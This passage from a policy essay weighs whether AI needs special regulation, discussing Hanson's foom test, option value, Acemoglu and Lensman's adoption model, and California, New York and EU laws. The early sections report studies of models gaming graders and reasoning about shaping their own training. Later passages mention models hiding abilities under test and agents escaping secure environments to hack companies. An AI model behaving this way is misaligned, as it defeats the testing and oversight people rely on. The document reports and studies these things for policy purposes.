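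This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that withholding a capability delays its spread by a few months at most. Since September, anyone with enough computing power has been able to run a strong hacking model with weak safeguards, which creates an unplanned test. If AI makes misuse far more harmful than earlier tools did, losses from cyberattacks should climb well beyond their earlier trend during 2027, unless defenders keep up by using the same tools, as they have in the past. The two months of data so far are too few to show which is happening.

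### Goals and hidden behaviour

Product safety law relies on products behaving in use roughly as they did in testing. About 11 million Volkswagen cars did not, because their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Ordinary law was enough to deal with this case because engineers had written the software on purpose and prosecutors could find them. It would work less well for an AI system that behaved differently under test for reasons its developer neither intended nor knew about.

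Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an early stage of this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. The researchers wanted to know whether a model learns to do what its developers want or what it believes the grader rewards. The two usually look the same because graders mostly reward what developers want.

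To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
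|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

More training made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers had planted those beliefs and tested intermediate versions that had received no safety training, so the numbers don't describe any product. But nobody deliberately trained the model to do this; the tendency grew as a side effect of training it to be capable. A developer could end up with a product that passes tests because it does what it believes the grader wants.

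*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, Apollo, October 2026) reports that in routine tests, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its actions might become training data and so shape later models, and took this into account in deciding what to do. Nobody had tried to provoke this reasoning. The model treated the goals it was protecting as ones its developers shared. A model would need the same kind of reasoning to protect a goal its developers didn't share by behaving well until training was over.

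Neither finding shows a model in ordinary use pursuing a hidden goal of its own. Such a case would be much stronger evidence, especially if it happened repeatedly and retraining failed to stop it. In the joint statement for Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI systems would continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They doubt that this makes AI exceptional, because they expect controls outside the model, such as limits on what it can access, to contain the damage. AI 2027 agrees about weaker systems but expects those controls to fail against superhuman ones.

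### Generality

American regulators divide their work by use, with separate agencies for drugs, aircraft and securities. This division still worked for electricity, which also had many uses, because an electric drill and an electric heart monitor are separate products that different agencies can inspect. It might work less well for AI, since a single model could both give medical advice and trade shares, and its next version might improve at both without anyone having planned it.

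Recent results in mathematics are the most striking evidence of what a single model can do. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about which shapes count as spheres, on 4 December, and a computer checked the main proof.

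These results show depth in one subject. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check an answer, and the model can practise against the checker. The same is true of programming and hacking. Better evidence would come from subjects where feedback is slow and experts disagree about what makes a good answer.

Results on AI's research judgement are mixed. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better political science studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste*, by Zhong, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), had six models read the scientific literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell well short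 on specific ideas. However, a model with better judgement than the researchers would also score badly on this test, because its proposals wouldn't resemble theirs.

AI's good study design in political science is still some evidence that its abilities are general, since nobody can check a study design the way a computer checks a proof. A regulator who expected those abilities to stay within subjects like mathematics would already have been surprised.

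### Hanson's narrower test

Hanson would accept hardly any of this as a reason for society to worry now. In a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that outsiders need to worry about AI control only if they expect a "foom", or if they want today's generation to keep control of all future generations, which he doubts is worth attempting.

A foom begins with one AI system and a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. The team finds an innovation that greatly improves the system, and the improved system helps them find more. Within hours to months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined at some decisive task, such as stealing resources or improving itself, and it in effect takes over. Hanson stresses that someone can expect machines to become far smarter than people soon, and a world full of them to grow much faster than ours, without expecting a foom. To expect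 a foom, they must also think that a single small project can outpace all its rivals, including others with AI of their own.

By this standard, the evidence from 2026 is mostly reassuring, because nobody is close to outgrowing everyone else combined. Several companies have improved quickly, each has caught up after falling behind, and an open-weight model matched some of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities within about five months.

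The test suits the danger it describes, but it is too strict as a general test of whether a technology needs special safeguards. Nuclear weapons would fail it. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, so it was not small, and the United States did not take over the world in the four years when it alone had the bomb. Yet almost nobody thinks lawsuits and competition would have been enough to control plutonium.

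Misuse and accidents could also do great damage without a takeover. A criminal could use AI to make a biological weapon that kills millions. After an accident, liability would still cover only what the AI's owner could pay.

The requirement that the project start small also excludes too much. A very large company or government that gained a decisive lead would be at least as hard for courts and competitors to restrain as a project that started small.

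### Predictions that both camps made

The joint statement is useful because the two teams wrote down what they expected before the events of 2026. They define strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) as something like "humans in the cloud". Such systems would learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and could do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it won't be normal if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in that case their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

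Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build strong AGI in the laboratory, because a system would have to learn from long contact with the real world. The three AI 2027 authors disagree, and gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for when it will happen.

| What both teams expected | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most existing benchmarks saturate, possibly by 2027 or 2028 | Models have largely solved many of them |
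| Before strong AGI, automation speeds up research, but not dramatically | METR estimates about double the pace at Anthropic |
| In early 2029, people still do most jobs | True so far |
| In early 2029, AI can't independently discover new science | AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics |

The last expectation has fared worst. In mathematics, it failed more than two years early. A doctoral student gets credit for solving a problem that a supervisor suggested, so the discoveries can count as independent even though people chose the problems and wrote the prompts. The expectation may still hold in the experimental sciences, because a model can't run a clinical trial by reasoning alone, and the evidence still suggests that people are better at choosing questions.

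Both camps made this mistake, so it doesn't simply vindicate AI 2027. But the AI 2027 camp had accepted the shared picture of early 2029 "only barely", so the surprise should move a neutral reader somewhat towards its view.

Narayanan has kept his position and stated its limit more clearly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, he said that his framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In October he made the case for AI as a normal technology on The Ezra Klein Show. According to the summary of that episode, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), he thinks AI is close enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to have a road map.

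To his credit, he has named a condition under which he would be wrong. A footnote to the joint statement does the same, saying that the normal-technology thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. But his condition is a "discontinuity", and the AI Futures Project doesn't predict one. In its model, progress is smooth throughout but becomes very fast. It compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one beside it but the slope is still very steep. If that model is right, someone waiting for a sudden break will never see one. A better condition would specify a speed, such as a year in which AI research moves five times as fast as it did in 2024.

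### What would change sceptics' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such conditions in a 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants discussed the subject at length, but neither group moved much towards the other.

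The institute then had them look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that a leading AI system could, without human help, copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR's findings of November 2026 concern the speed of research, not these abilities.

The participants estimated that learning the answer to even that crux would close the gap of about 20 percentage points by roughly one point on average. This is partly because the groups started from different reference classes, and a test result from 2030 would not settle which one is right. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid destruction of humanity is unlikely. The worried group reasoned that when a more capable species arrives, less capable ones often die out.

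The groups were much closer about the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. They disagreed mostly about how soon AI could do such damage, and the measurements of research speed are most directly relevant to that question.

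## Whether to wait for that evidence

How soon AI could do serious damage also determines how long governments can safely wait for better evidence. Hanson has argued for waiting since long before the current boom, and his argument depends heavily on there being plenty of time.

### Planning for nuclear war in the year 1000

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson compares early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He thinks they could have founded a field of study, but the work would have been wasted because they knew nothing about uranium or telephones. Hanson thinks useful work on a technology's dangers usually starts from concrete designs, and that most problems should wait until they appear in substantial form.

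Another reason to wait is that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later, as *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, on Overcoming Bias, points out. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century, but to only $1.6 million in ten years.

Hanson grants that people would have to prepare early if AI might leap to great power without warning, because even an average wait of two centuries would mean a 1-in-200 chance each year. He thinks such leaps are rare because most innovation consists of many small improvements. Even the performance of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly. He therefore expects clear signs of trouble before it is too late. He also worries that after years of premature alarm, the public will ignore warnings when they matter.

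In 2019 Hanson thought advanced AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. Nobody has yet built an AI that can do everything people can, so his estimate hasn't strictly been refuted, but it now looks much too long. AI has since settled famous problems in mathematics and begun to speed up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Hanson's view. In their joint statement with the AI 2027 team, published by Asterisk, the two expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. Hanson also suggested tracking progress by the automation of American jobs, and by that measure AI has changed little so far.

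The comparison with the year 1000 fails if advanced AI is close. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* responds to a later version of the comparison, set in 1500. It grants that it is hard to plan for controlling an unfamiliar technology, but objects that nobody in 1500 was a decade or two away from having to do it. Hanson's own rule supports this objection. He said people should build up a field when doing so would take about as long as the time left until they need it. Training researchers and setting up a competent agency might take ten years, so his rule would recommend waiting if advanced AI is a century away and starting now if it is ten or twenty years away.

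His prediction that problems would become apparent has held up better. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. These incidents gave a concrete warning before any catastrophe. Whether such warnings come early enough depends on how quickly people can respond to them.

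### Early rules and bad forecasts

People who write rules early also have to guess what a technology will become. In 1865 the British Parliament, with heavy steam engines in mind, required every self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk ahead with a red flag. When light petrol cars arrived thirty years later, the law still required somebody to walk in front of them, though no longer with a flag. Parliament exempted these cars in 1896.

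European legislators had a similar problem with AI. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems mainly by their intended use, such as hiring staff or running a power grid. ChatGPT came out the following year and had no single intended use, so legislators had to add a separate set of rules for general-purpose models before the act passed.

Sceptics have also made bad forecasts. In *Import AI 463*, Clark summarises a paper by the legal scholar Matthew Tokson that collects examples. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr doubted that anyone would achieve nuclear fission shortly before somebody did. The economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine. A government that waits also relies on a forecast that nothing irreparable will happen before better evidence arrives. So the poor record of forecasting is a good reason to avoid detailed rules that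 depend on predictions, but it doesn't favour having no rules.

### Control and knowledge

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and companies depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. American refiners could have dropped leaded petrol with little disruption in 1923, but by the 1970s carmakers had spent decades designing engines around it.

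Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast the harms well enough for governments to regulate everything early. He recommended choices that people can correct easily and that reveal mistakes quickly.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report, published in February, is the second in a series that governments began after a 2023 summit, and it makes no policy recommendations. People on different sides of the debate worked on it, including Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

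Collingridge's dilemma assumes that people at least learn more about a technology as time passes. Bengio and colleagues give a reason to doubt this for AI. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Meanwhile, dependence on AI is growing. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week when the report appeared. A government that waits could therefore lose much of its ability to change course while learning less than it hoped.

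Some companies have already acted on incomplete evidence. In 2025 several of them released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

### What it is worth to keep an option open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions that nobody can undo. Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam worth $60 million. There is a 50% chance that the valley contains a plant worth $100 million as the source of a new drug, and a one-year survey would show whether it does. If the government had to choose now, it would build the dam, because the valley is worth only $50 million on average. If it waits for the survey, it can keep the valley when the plant is there and build the dam when it isn't, for an average of $80 million. The extra $20 million is the option value of leaving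 the valley alone for a year, and waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. If the survey couldn't show whether the plant was there, the option value would be zero.

Publishing a powerful AI model for anyone to download is the closest match to flooding the valley, since nobody can recall the copies. Testing the model for a few months first keeps both choices open, as the biologists' pause did in 1974.

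But a law can also be hard to undo. The EU, for example, took 36 years to relax its rules on engineered crops. In 2000 Pindyck, one of Weitzman's critics, made a similar point about climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, which favours acting early. But companies can't get back the money they spend on equipment to cut emissions, which favours waiting until the need is clearer. A licensing agency for AI could also be hard to close once it had hired staff, and the companies with licences might defend a system that kept out new rivals.

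*C* in the break-even rule should therefore include the value of the option that a permanent rule gives up. An expiry date reduces that loss, because the rule lapses unless legislators renew it. The same reasoning supports a temporary restriction on publishing a model over both a permanent ban and immediate publication, if somebody uses the time to test the model.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

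In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman combined these ideas in a model of how fast a society should adopt a technology like AI. The model's economy has many sectors, such as education and banking, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back.

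Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes's rule, the chance that one is still coming falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage.

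A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year is greater than

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × *D*

Here *μ* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck with the new technology. *D* is how much a stuck sector loses over all later years compared with one that goes back to the old technology.

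Surprisingly, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's power, because a more capable AI does more harm when somebody misuses it. They discount the future at 4% a year. At that rate, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about $71. With 3.8% growth, the present value is $500. The benefits grow too, but a short delay gives up only the earliest of them, while getting stuck with the technology means suffering all the later damage.

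Suppose a disaster in some sector would do yearly damage worth three times the sector's output, and the chance of getting stuck is 50%. After 20 years without a disaster, the formula gives these figures for every $100 of output from the old technology.

| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output this year from switching | $13 | $43 |
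| Expected loss from getting stuck | $44 | $312 |

The faster technology offers about three times the gain but seven times the expected loss. This sector should switch to the slower technology after about 35 years and to the faster one after about 48. For the whole economy, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years for the slower technology and almost 60 for the faster one.

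Companies would adopt the technology sooner than this, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-written disinformation, for example, could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing risky uses, or keeping the technology out of only the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Their second proposal is a special safeguard that loosens as evidence of safety builds up.

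The paradox about faster technology depends on the discount rate and the size of the damage. At a discount rate of 6% instead of 4%, the same sector should switch to the slower technology after about 25 years and to the faster one after about 17, so the paradox disappears. It also disappears in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman add that any chance of large damage still lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

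Their assumption about learning matters even more. In the model, a year without a disaster is equally reassuring however few people use the technology, so delaying adoption loses no information. Gans (2024) studied the case where regulators instead learn about harms from use, and found that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. Both teams behind the joint statement agree that wider use of AI in the economy helps people learn about its risks.

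Years without serious harm are also less reassuring about AI, because developers keep replacing their systems with stronger ones. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, all the damage comes through sectors that have adopted the technology, so the model omits damage from criminals who run AI at home and from accidents inside AI companies.

The model therefore supports adopting AI in stages, with dangerous uses last, but its figures of 40 and 60 years aren't a timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman advise interpreting the results cautiously, and say that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

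### Asking for evidence in order to delay

People sometimes demand evidence because they don't want any rules. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that tobacco companies, and later fossil fuel companies, used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and that AI companies can do the same.

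They add that a high standard of evidence favours action on harms that are easy to measure, such as how often a hiring tool rejects women, over action on disasters that haven't happened yet. Much of the relevant evidence also belongs to the companies that regulators would restrict. Casper and his co-authors conclude that governments that want evidence-based policy should start with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

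One reply is that acting on weak evidence also produces bad policies, such as the American swine flu vaccination program of 1976. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also cases where the warnings turned out to be right, so we can't use them to judge how often a demand for more evidence is reasonable. A company may have selfish motives for asking for more evidence and still be right that the existing evidence is poor.

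One can often tell an honest demand for evidence from a delaying tactic by asking what evidence would be enough and whether the person demanding it supports collecting it. Tobacco companies kept their own research on smoking secret. An AI developer who calls a risk unproven while opposing a duty to publish its test results deserves similar suspicion.

### Measures that both sides accept

Disclosure rules, incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protections produce evidence, so people can support them without first agreeing on whether AI is exceptional. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers around the world agree, recommends more transparency and reporting from developers, partly because this would help research on the risks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington,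 calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

The joint statement of November 2025 goes further. Both teams want the law to make developers of the most advanced systems disclose their safety measures. They want developers to explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe, and independent auditors to test systems during training as well as at the end. They support stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. They also think governments should build enough expertise to follow the industry, and should watch for any company secretly using AI to improve its own AI rapidly.

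Some of this is now law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the new approach "very light-touch". New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened a portal in November for developers to register by that date, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* dates the Commission's power to enforce it from 2 August 2026.

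| Measure | Joint statement | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety measures | Yes | Developers publish them | Developers publish them | Mostly to regulators |
| Incident reports | Yes | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Outside audits | Yes | Optional, but developers disclose them | Optional, but developers disclose them | Regulators can test models themselves |
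| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Not in this law | Yes |
| Restrictions triggered by test results | Not mentioned | Developers choose the triggers | Developers choose the triggers | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's law sets stricter deadlines for reporting incidents than California's. The law is weaker in other ways. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped mandatory audits and whistleblower protection from the final version.

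The definition of an incident also limits how much people can learn from incident reports. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over it, if somebody dies or gets hurt. They must also report when a model deceives them, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Many near misses therefore don't have to be reported. Airlines learn a great deal from near misses, and they would be especially useful for AI because they can provide evidence before a disaster happens.

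The public will also learn slowly. New York exempts incident reports from its freedom-of-information law, and the new office will send its first anonymised summary to the governor and legislators in 2028. But large developers must send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally every three months, though a developer can ask for a different schedule. This could help officials notice the secret acceleration that worries both teams.

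Legislatures could go beyond gathering evidence by adopting if-then rules, which impose restrictions when tests give certain results. For example, a legislature could decide now that a developer must add strong security if tests show that its model can help a novice make a biological weapon. People who disagree about the danger can accept the same rule, because a sceptic expects that the restrictions will never be triggered and that the rule will be little burden. But someone has to choose the trigger and run the test, and the California and New York laws let developers choose their own triggers. Under both laws, developers can be fined for breaking their own published policies, but New York's fines reach only $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little to a company with billions in revenue. A company can also avoid violations by writing a vague policy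 instead of a demanding one.

If-then rules also depend on good tests. A model that recognises a test and hides an ability won't trigger the rule. Audits during training and protection for employees who speak up partly address this by giving regulators evidence beyond the developer's final test.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to put most of the effort into resilience. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a society that relied on nonproliferation would neglect its other defences, and so would suffer more if a cheaper way to train models made nonproliferation fail.

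Biological weapons are their clearest example of where resilience could help. AI may make instructions easier to find, but an attacker still has to get materials, use special equipment and learn skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can obstruct those steps without restricting any model. Figures that BISI takes from the International AI Safety Report suggest that nonproliferation has already partly failed here. Of the best-performing AI tools for biology, 23% have a high potential for misuse, and most of those are fully open-source. Of 375 AI tools for biology, only 3% have any safeguards.

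The main objection is that resilience may take too long. An AI company can release a model in a day, but thousands of hospitals, schools and local governments have to repair their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit much of this. They call the American government's work on resilience underwhelming, and blame veto points and procedures that have built up over decades. Resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan also complain that Washington hasn't taken concrete action even on transparency and audits, where the two camps agree.

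They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is good advice, but it doesn't help a hospital that attackers could reach next year. If resilience is slow to build for reasons that have lasted decades, a plan that relies on it needs some way to gain time.

Limited releases can give a little time to assess a model and prepare defences. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the American government asked OpenAI to restrict an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model's abilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that brief delays of this kind can help defenders prepare, so the two approaches conflict less than their labels imply.

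How much a delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to secure their systems, and attackers get a strong hacking model five months after defenders do. If the hospitals start work at once, they are exposed for 13 months instead of 18. If they wait until the first attack, the delay does not shorten their exposure. Longer delays would help more, but they would require the restrictions on open models that Kapoor and Narayanan oppose.
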